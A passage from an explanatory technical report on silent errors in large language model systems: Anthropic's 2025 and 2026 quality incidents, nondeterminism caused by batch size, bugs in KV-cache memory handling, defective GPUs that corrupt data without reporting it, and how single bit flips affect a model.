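By August 2025, the engineers had rewritten the sampling code to fix the mismatch. They removed the December workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens. The operation saves time by tolerating mistakes among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

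Anthropic dates the deployment of the new code to August 25 in its summary of the bug and to August 26 in its technical account. *Model output quality* (2025), the status log Anthropic kept during the incident, also dates the bug from August 26.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but right ones on ordinary processors, and sent it to the compiler's developers. This is strong evidence that the fault existed, but the evidence about which models it affected is less complete. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and received user reports about Opus 3 that fitted it, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

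Anthropic rolled back the change for all three models, then switched to exact top-k, which doesn't use the faulty operation. Its engineers had previously avoided exact top-k because it was slow, but they found during the investigation that the slowdown was no longer prohibitive. The switch protected users while the compiler team was still working on a repair.

### Two other bugs in the same weeks

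The other two bugs were already affecting users while engineers looked for the compiler fault. On August 5, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests over its servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

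About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a small error rate can reach many users, because each of them sends many messages. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30

of encountering the fault at least once. The real requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky": once a server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

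The Thai characters came from the third bug. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers, and a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. The bug could also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers rolled the change back. Anthropic does not describe this bug or the routing error as latent. Both seem to have caused errors from the day they were introduced, whereas a workaround had hidden the compiler fault for months.

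### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. On September 9, its status log still listed only two bugs. The company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand, and releases changes to a small group of users first, but these steps didn't catch the problem in time.

The fault was hard to detect partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a stray character in the middle of a calculation may still reach the right answer, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer will miss the error. The benchmark scores were also noisy, so a small drop looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported, which made it harder to find examples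 of the fault.

The bugs overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. They produced different symptoms at different rates on the different kinds of hardware that Anthropic uses, so together they looked like a vague decline in quality with no single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to load balancing.

An earlier incident at OpenAI was much easier to notice than the one at Anthropic, where most of Claude's answers still looked plausible. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to produce word sequences that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug, and kernels, the routines that do a model's arithmetic on GPUs, gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI reported that it had identified the issue seven minutes after announcing its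 investigation, and that ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later.

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, where they could catch errors such as the misrouting, and to build debugging tools that work within its privacy rules. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

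### A session left idle for an hour

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second postmortem, about Claude Code. It describes a caching bug that is the real counterpart of the forgetful cooking assistant from the start of this report. When Claude works on a program, it writes out its reasoning, and Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each later request so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits.

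Processing a long session takes a lot of computation, so the system caches the work it has already done on the prompt. It deletes the cache after a period of inactivity, and the next request has to process the whole session again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returning to a 900,000-token session would use up a significant part of their usage limit on one message.

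On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to drop the old reasoning once and then resume sending the full history. Because of a bug, it kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn until the session ended. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used tools strangely. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's limits faster, because a prompt with missing parts no longer matched the cache.

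Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people testing the tool. One changed how messages queued on the servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews, tests of single functions and of the whole system, automated verification, and everyday use by staff. Most of these checks were unlikely to catch the bug unless they included a session that had been idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

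Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two of its own models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company doesn't report how many false alarms such reviews produce.

The postmortem also covers two deliberate changes to settings. Anthropic misjudged the drawbacks of both, but they weren't latent faults, because they took effect on release and needed no unusual condition to trigger them. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays, and on April 7 it reversed this after complaints. On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of tools and at most 100 in most final answers. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance,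 and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Some outside evidence supports the users' complaints. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model increasingly edited code without studying it first. The caching bug could explain this, but so could the model reasoning less by default.

After this incident, Anthropic said more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It is giving its review tool access to more of the surrounding code and promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to the model's standing instructions. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period. The 2025 remedies had focused on the servers that run the model, but this bug was in the product around it.

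### How other people's requests change an answer

Batch size helped to trigger the compiler fault, but it can also change an answer when nothing is broken. The reason is the rounding described earlier. In bfloat16,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can change the rounded result. A GPU has many cores that work at the same time. In a large batch, the software can keep them all busy by giving each core complete sums. A core that gets 256, 1 and 1 adds them from left to right and reaches 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between two of them. One core takes the 256, the other adds 1 + 1, and the total is 258. The discrepancy is much smaller in real kernels, which usually add in a more precise format.

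*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes most of the variation in a model's answers to the same request to changes in server load, which alter the batch size. Many engineers had blamed parallel work finishing in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't see or control what others send.

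Thinking Machines measured the effect on a large model, Qwen3-235B, by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should always produce the same text. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

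The researchers then rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. For example, ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. The new version always uses parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however many cores are free. The new kernels made all 1,000 answers the same, but they were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement.

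### Telling rounding from a bug

Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions are right. Each order of addition gives a result within the normal precision of the format, and the model's design does not make any one order correct, so the variation is not in itself a bug. Checking whether a repeated prompt gets the same answer is a poor test for faults in serving software, because healthy software also gives different answers.

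Usually the variation is too small to change a token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token moved when the computing set-up changed. On two sets of maths problems, the average standard deviation was between 0.002 and 0.006 in bfloat16, and below 0.001 in FP16, another 16-bit format with steps one-eighth the size. Even when the chosen token changes, the final answer may be just as correct, for example if "the" becomes "that".

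Small differences still matter in some uses. A model that reasons at length may follow a different line of thought after one early token changes, which can affect its benchmark score. Small differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each one and learns from the scores. Developers often use fast serving software to write the answers and separate training software to update the weights, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the scores collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this difference. Training went smoothly when they either corrected for it mathematically or made both programs give identical results.

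Rounding can also become a defect if software uses low precision in the wrong place. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a real case in which a running sum in bfloat16 accumulated errors and made an embedding model's results differ from those of the reference version.

They offer a practical way to distinguish ordinary rounding from a bug. They run one component of the model in the suspect software and in trusted reference software, both at low precision, and then run the reference again at full precision. With X as the suspect result, R as the low-precision reference and Y as the full-precision reference, they compute

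error ratio = ‖X − Y‖ / (‖R − Y‖ + ε),

where ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ordinary rounding moves the reference by 0.020 and the suspect component is off by 0.022, the ratio is 1.1 and there is probably nothing wrong. If the component is off by 0.2, the ratio is 10. For 99% of healthy components, the ratio stayed at or below 1.41, while in components with known bugs it ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. This separation is impressive, but Gu and colleagues note that the method suits bugs that cause a repeatable difference. It is less useful for timing bugs, which may not appear when an engineer runs the comparison.

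### When one request overwrites another

Some bugs in memory management pass information from one user to another, which changing the order of addition doesn't do. A serving engine keeps the key-value caches of many conversations in one large area of GPU memory. It divides this area into small blocks and uses a table to record which blocks belong to which request. When several requests start with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, the engine stores the cache for that text once and shares it among them.

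*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs in this machinery from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source engines, and reports eight new ones. In one of the SGLang bugs, a request that begins "It is" finishes, and the engine keeps its block of stored numbers for later requests to reuse, but mistakenly marks the block as free. A second request gets the block and overwrites it with the numbers for "I see". When a third request begins "It is", the engine gives it the saved block, so the model works from the numbers for "I see". The engine doesn't crash, because every read and write stays inside memory it owns.

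Most of the bugs occur only when features or events combine. *Speculative decoding*, which appears in the table, speeds up a model by quickly guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses.

| Engine | What goes wrong | Conditions that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | A request writes into a block that others share | Speculative decoding, scheduling of the next step in advance, and input that arrives in pieces |
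| vLLM | A request reads a block that the engine never filled | Prediction of several tokens at once, and a cache restored from the main computer's memory |
| SGLang | A request uses a block after the engine has freed it | A recorded sequence of GPU commands, and an earlier request that someone cancelled |
| SGLang | A request reads saved data that the engine never wrote | Compressed checkpoints of the model's state, and a short request |

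Each feature may work well on its own, but developers are unlikely to test every combination on every model and chip. An engine with 20 optional features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, not counting differences in request timing.

Tests that send one request at a time can miss such bugs. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) describes one found while developing software that runs several AI agents on one device. When two requests ran together with saved caches, the model ended its answer at the first token. The developer's verification script ran the requests one after the other, so it didn't trigger the bug. The bug was found only because a speed test returned an empty answer.

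*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that sends serving engines many requests at carefully varied times. The tool found 15 faults in vLLM and SGLang, and the engines' developers have confirmed ten. Some faults let one request contaminate another's answer, and others caused delays or later crashes. The faults could occur without any malformed request, so a busy service might encounter them in ordinary use.

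### How typical are these cases?

The broadest survey suggests that crashes are more common than silent errors, at least among the bugs people report. Unexpected outputs made up 13% of the symptoms in the 929 bugs of *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. In 102 cases, the engine produced wrong text:

| What users saw | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
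| Different answers with all randomness switched off | 17 |
| Answers far too short or too long | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

Several of these symptoms look just like those of a glitch token, and faulty chips can add to the confusion.

Settings cause many more of the reported bugs than timing does. The survey attributes 105 bugs to individual settings or combinations of settings that the engine mishandled, 39 to requests or processes that interfered with one another, 17 to mismatched number formats and 11 to cache management. In one concurrency bug in Llama.cpp, an engine that can run on personal computers, workers shared a variable when each should have had its own copy. Using the survey's classification, the researchers automatically generated combinations of settings for Llama.cpp and found two new bugs, which the developers fixed.

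Gu and colleagues studied only silent errors, using 70 resolved reports from vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom (43.8%) was a lower benchmark score, with answers that still looked reasonable. About half of the errors came from model-specific code or low-level kernels, and 30.6% came from the engine's general machinery. The remaining 19.4% came from limited numerical precision rather than from a mistake in the program's logic.

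One of these errors affected Google's Gemma 3 model in vLLM. Some of the model's layers should use only recent text, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. Accuracy on a common benchmark fell by nearly 30%. When asked to add up a food order, the model gave the correct total of $29 in the reference software but $100 in vLLM, in the same confident style. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations, so the few weeks Anthropic needed in 2025 don't look unusual.

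Existing tests seem to miss many of these faults. *Beyond Microservices* cites an analysis of bugs in vLLM and Transformers, another popular library. The analysis found that most of the bugs had escaped existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate. It attributed about 40% of the bugs to code that used another component's interface incorrectly.

All these surveys use public bug reports from open-source software, and they probably undercount faults that depend on load or timing. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* left out unresolved reports and those without informative comments, and a bug that nobody can reproduce is likely to end up in one of those groups. Gu and colleagues also dropped four candidate bugs from their own experiments because reproducing them required either an old version of the software or very specific conditions of concurrency and text length.

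## When does hardware compute a wrong result without reporting it?

Engineers at ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The loss spiked in the first two runs. The next two had no spikes, and then the spikes returned at different steps. A mistake in the code would normally show up at the same point every time, so the engineers stopped the job, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 GPUs that silently corrupted data. When they compared defective GPUs with healthy ones, the clock speeds, temperatures and memory error counts all looked normal.

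### One-off upsets and lasting defects

A healthy chip can compute a wrong result when a particle from space strikes it and flips a bit without damaging the circuit. The next calculation then comes out right. Engineers call this a transient fault.

A recent but disputed example comes from aviation. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey pitched suddenly. US investigators say 22 people were injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. In November, Airbus said its analysis had revealed that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" data that the flight controls need, and European regulators ordered airlines to deal with the problem, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*.

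Airbus attributes the fault to solar radiation, but Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, thinks the sun's radiation was too weak and blames cosmic rays from a distant supernova. His view deserves some caution because it comes from RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026), a tabloid story that also describes the aircraft falling thousands of feet. The remedy for about two-thirds of the affected aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. If radiation did cause the upset, whatever its source, the older software presumably tolerated it better.

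Lasting defects can make the same chip go wrong again and again. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces them to three causes: manufacturing faults that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear from long use. Some defects leave part of a circuit stuck at 0 or 1. Others only slow a circuit, so the chip may give wrong answers at some voltages or clock speeds and right ones at others.

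Suppose a chip's clock allows 0.5 nanoseconds for each step, and a signal normally takes 0.45 nanoseconds to pass through an adding circuit. A worn transistor raises this to 0.49, which is still within the limit. If a heavy workload then lowers the voltage and slows every circuit by 5%, a healthy adding circuit takes about 0.47 nanoseconds, but the worn one takes 0.51, so the next circuit reads its result before it is ready.

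Whether the fault appears can also depend on the numbers being added. Adding 1 to the binary number 0100 changes only the last digit. Adding 1 to 0111 sends a carry through every digit, which takes longer, so the worn adder might get the first sum right and the second one wrong.

Lasting defects seem to cause most silent corruption in AI data centres. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that radiation upsets are comparatively rare on the ground. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarising an account by Meta, reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for upsets from cosmic rays. The summary gives no time period for either figure.

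The best direct evidence comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. All the incidents recurred on the same devices. The monitoring software confirms an error by comparing two runs of the same calculation, so it should also have caught one-off errors in the calculations it checked. However, it checked some kinds of calculation only occasionally, so it may have missed a few.

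### Why error-correcting memory doesn't help

Data-centre chips usually have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The simplest version has one extra bit, set to 0 if the data contains an even number of 1s and to 1 if it contains an odd number. The binary form of 15 is 1111, so its extra bit is 0. If a particle changes the stored number to 1101, which has three 1s, the extra bit no longer matches the data and the memory can report an error.

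Suppose a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 5 as 14, or 1110 in binary. The memory counts three 1s and stores an extra bit of 1 to make the total even. When the program reads the number back, the extra bit still matches it, so the memory reports no error. The check can't catch the mistake because it happened before the memory calculated the extra bit.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it can still miss three or more flips, as well as errors on unprotected connections between parts of a chip. Protecting all the arithmetic in a similar way would take a lot of extra circuitry, in the extreme case a second copy of each circuit to check the first.

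Error-correcting memory can also miss errors. In one incident found by Lei and colleagues, a GPU saved a number and read it back with one bit changed, and the memory neither corrected nor reported the error. Such cases are probably uncommon, since Zheng and colleagues, working at the same company, had ruled out memory as a source of the silent corruption they studied.

### What triggers a defective chip?

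Two papers from 2021 brought the problem to wider attention: *Silent data corruptions at scale* by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, and *Cores that don't count* by Hochschild and colleagues at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that some devices have defects that appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use. Google's engineers first had problems with such chips in 2016 or 2017.

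More recent work on GPUs has found much more specific triggers. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made mistakes when multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), repeating the multiplication in six number formats. The formats included FP32 and FP64, which use 32 and 64 bits, TF32, a shortened form of FP32, and INT8, which holds small whole numbers.

| Format | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
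|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| FP64 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| TF32 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| INT8 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| bfloat16 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| FP16 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

A test that used only bfloat16 and FP16 would have passed all four GPUs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for high-precision arithmetic fail more often because they are larger and more complex, so defects can occur in more places. This is a guess because it is based on only four GPUs.

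Whether a faulty chip gives a wrong result can also depend on the size of the numbers. One GPU in the same study gave wrong results only when its inputs fell within certain bands of values. Lei and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scaled the inputs to a faulty multiplication up and down. In another case, they traced the errors to a single execution unit, one of the many small processors inside a GPU. Its matrix circuits multiplied incorrectly, while its ordinary circuits got the right answer from the same inputs.

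Inputs that can trigger a fault don't always do so. On a GPU that had already corrupted data, Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings, and only one run differed from the others. Zheng and colleagues replayed on each of their GPUs the calculations that had first raised suspicion about it. The worst GPUs failed every time, and those that failed least often did so about once in 100 million replays. The fault probably also depends on some physical condition, such as a brief dip in voltage, that the software doesn't record.

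These conditions change during normal operation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, says that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected how the GPUs adjusted their voltage and clock speed. Meta doesn't link this to wrong results, but a GPU with a marginal circuit could fail at midday even if it works correctly at night.

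A restart can also hide the fault for a while. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU after a diagnostic tool flagged it for a memory fault, and the GPU then passed every offline test. A month later, it was corrupting data again, and the tool reported the same fault.

### How many chips are defective?

Google has published the most detailed figures for a whole fleet. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. Most of these defects cause crashes or other obvious trouble, but about 1,000 chips in every million can silently corrupt data. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 such chips.

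The rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms and was not clearly lower on newer ones. Mitra and colleagues treat these numbers as lower bounds because their tests also miss some defective chips.

A defective chip still computes nearly all results correctly. Google's engineers measured how often AI chips known to be defective made errors in real use by adding checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. The median defective chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days if checked continuously. That is far more often than radiation would cause an error in a single chip, but rare enough for a short test to miss.

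Researchers disagree somewhat about when the defects develop. A quarter of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed in tests before they went into service, and another quarter within the first two months, but 40% first showed errors after about a year. They conclude that the GPUs were wearing out, and the manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of their circuits. Mitra and colleagues, by contrast, usually see failures long before a chip should wear out. They class 29% of the defective chips that Google returned for analysis as early-life failures, meaning that the chips now failed tests they had once passed.

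The date of a GPU's first error can be misleading, because a GPU that errs only on rare inputs could have been defective from the start but not received those inputs for a year. The GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study typically made more and more errors after their first, which is stronger evidence of wear. Examining defective chips doesn't always show whether wear was the cause. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the manufacturers, choosing ones that look interesting, and the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of those.

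### How often does this affect a training run?

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unplanned. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of the unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption. Meta's report lists silent corruption as a suspected hardware problem, so the six are best read as its engineers' judgement.

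The whole period adds up to

16,000 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 20.7 million GPU-hours,

which is about 3.5 million GPU-hours per event. A single GPU would have to run for almost 400 years to use up that much time. Yet for the cluster as a whole, six events in 54 days is one every nine days. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models is similar, at one event every week or two.

The 400-year figure is an average, and hardly any GPU fits it. A healthy GPU may never silently corrupt anything in its working life, while a defective one may do so every few seconds or every few days. A company can therefore lower the rate by finding and removing a handful of bad GPUs. ByteDance did this during Lei and colleagues' study, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half to five in the second.

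Meta's count also leaves out every event that nobody noticed. Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible training failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without the monitoring software. Scaled to a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, ByteDance's rate is one incident every five days, or one a month if only the visible failures are counted. The comparison with Meta is rough because the two companies used different clusters and methods of finding errors.

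Engineers may also notice an error and blame the software. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU corrupted a count of how many tokens to send to each part of a model. The program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched table sizes, though the code there was correct. Zheng and colleagues say that in such cases engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug and consider the hardware only when they have run out of other explanations. A software bug can also be mistaken for faulty hardware. Lei and colleagues traced one such alarm from their monitoring software to a bug in the training framework, which had written data outside its proper area of memory.

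### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues studied what a defective chip does to a model over thousands of steps, which can't be learned by counting incidents. They trained models on 15 machines, or nodes, that had silently corrupted data. Each node contained several AI chips. A cloud provider had pulled the nodes from service because they failed its stress tests, which included a short training run with known correct results. Some nodes had been healthy at first and began to fail only after customers had used them for training.

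The study included only nodes with faults that the provider's tests could detect, so it can't show how common faulty nodes are. Nodes with faults that the tests miss may also behave differently. The study does show how real defects behave, which researchers can only approximate by flipping bits on purpose.

Ma and colleagues paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every calculation so healthy nodes always produced bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference between the results from a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

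In the first experiment, they compared the results after each main block of a layer: the attention block, and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They then overwrote the faulty node's results with the correct ones, so that errors couldn't build up. In the second experiment, they let errors spread through a whole training step, compared the gradients, and reset the weights before the next step. They measured the worst disturbance on each node as

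noise ratio = max ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g′ is the gradient from the faulty node, g is the correct one, and the maximum is taken over all the training steps. The table shows five of the 15 nodes.

| Node | Wrong values in attention, first experiment | Worst gradient noise, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9 in 100 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 4.8 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 6.5 in 100 billion | 3.7% |
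| 2 | None | 0.2% |

The frequency and size of errors varied enormously from node to node. On Node 10, the wrong attention values in the worst step were off by an average of more than 1,000 times the correct value. On Node 15, where errors occurred only in the backward calculation that produces gradients, the worst average error was less than 2%.

The errors also came in bursts. Node 7 had no attention errors for most of the run, then sudden spikes. Nodes 10 and 11 had the most errors in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a training job puts extra load on the whole machine.

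Three nodes, including Node 2, made no errors in the first experiment but did in the second. Node 14 rarely made errors in the first but disturbed the gradient at every step in the second. Ma and colleagues think the first experiment triggered fewer errors because stopping after every block to compare results left the chips idle part of the time, which lightened their load. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the error rates also fell, so looking closely for such a fault may suppress its errors.

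The gradient noise was small on every node, at most 5.1%. But when Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the errors in a third experiment, the weights on the faulty nodes drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. Node 13's weights didn't drift for 450 steps, but then they began to drift quickly too.

Most nodes drifted at a similar speed, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a small error puts training on a slightly different path, and that later steps widen the gap even without further errors. Throughout the experiment, the loss on the faulty nodes stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, so an engineer watching the loss would not have noticed the errors.

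Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained on most of the faulty nodes scored about as well as those trained on a healthy node. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy node altered the models' answers at least as much as training on these faulty nodes did.

On one set of questions, though, the loss spiked on several nodes. Most of these runs recovered and produced a normal model, but on Node 6 the spike came near the end and the finished model got every question wrong. The same node produced a usable model on other tasks.

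Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes when they trained models from scratch, but the runs may have been too short or the models too small to show any. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty node. In a large cluster, one faulty node would contribute only a small part of each gradient, which should dilute most errors, although an extremely large error could still spoil the update for every machine.

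## What does one corrupted number do to a model?

Ma and colleagues measured how real defective machines affect a model, but they couldn't choose which number went wrong or when. Researchers can control both with fault injection, in which they deliberately flip bits while a healthy chip trains or runs a model, then compare the result with a fault-free run. Most flips have no noticeable effect, but a few ruin the model, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

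### Flipping one bit

In bfloat16, with its eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, the closest number to 0.01 has the exponent 120 and the fraction 36:

2^(120 − 127) × (1 + 36/128) ≈ 0.01.

In binary, 120 is 01111000. If a fault flips the last digit, the exponent becomes 121 and the number doubles to about 0.02. If it flips the first digit, the exponent becomes 248 and the number jumps to about 3.4 × 10^36.

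Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule. Number the exponent bits from right to left, starting with j = 0. When bit j goes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of

2^(2^j),

and when the bit goes from 1 to 0, the number shrinks by the same factor. For 0.01, the eight possible flips give these results:

| Exponent bit j | Bit in 0.01 | Effect of the flip | Result |
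|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | × 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | × 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | × 16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | ÷ 256 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 1 | ÷ 65,536 | 1.5 × 10^−7 |
| 5 | 1 | ÷ 4.3 billion | 2.3 × 10^−12 |
| 6 | 1 | ÷ 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^−22 |
| 7 | 0 | × 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.4 × 10^36 |

The top exponent bit is the dangerous one to flip. It is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most of a language model's weights, so flipping it usually makes the number enormous. Flipping a fraction bit matters far less. At worst, it turns 0.01 into 0.014. Flips that shrink a number are usually harmless because the model adds that number to thousands of others.

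The rule holds only if the old and new values are both finite. Flipping the top exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 turns it into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the value normally used for the result of a meaningless calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Arithmetic on a NaN generally gives another NaN, so a single NaN can spread through the whole model.

Chai and colleagues traced a flip of this kind through a language model's calculations. The flip changed a number from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. The number was stored in a 32-bit format that also has eight exponent bits. The next steps multiplied other numbers by it, and the model produced the wrong text without any warning.

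### What contains an error and what lets it through

The harm also depends on what the model does next with the wrong number. Attention, for example, takes a weighted average of lists of numbers v(j), called values. To get the weights, the model computes two other kinds of list, a query for the current token and a key for every token it can draw on. It scores each token by multiplying the query and that token's key entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into the weights.

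Suppose a token attends equally to two earlier tokens, whose value vectors have 2 and 4 in the same position. The output in that position is their average, 3. If a fault in a key gives the second token an enormous score, softmax gives that token all the weight and the output becomes 4, which is wrong but of ordinary size. If the fault instead changes the 4 to 4 × 10^30, the output becomes 2 × 10^30. Softmax therefore limits the output error caused by faults in queries and keys, but not by faults in values.

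Normalization also limits the size of an error, but if the error is very large, almost nothing else is left in the data. Before the main calculations in each layer, most models rescale a token's list of numbers to a normal overall size, often by dividing it by its root mean square, a kind of average. If a fault changes one number to 10 in a list of 2,048 numbers that are all about 1, normalization shrinks the others by only 2%. If the fault changes that number to a million instead, normalization brings it down to about 45 but shrinks every other number to about 0.00005.

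Each part of a layer also adds its result to the list it received instead of replacing that list, which is called a residual connection. A small error is then one contribution among many, but a huge error stays in the list and is passed to every later layer.

### Training errors that fade and errors that last

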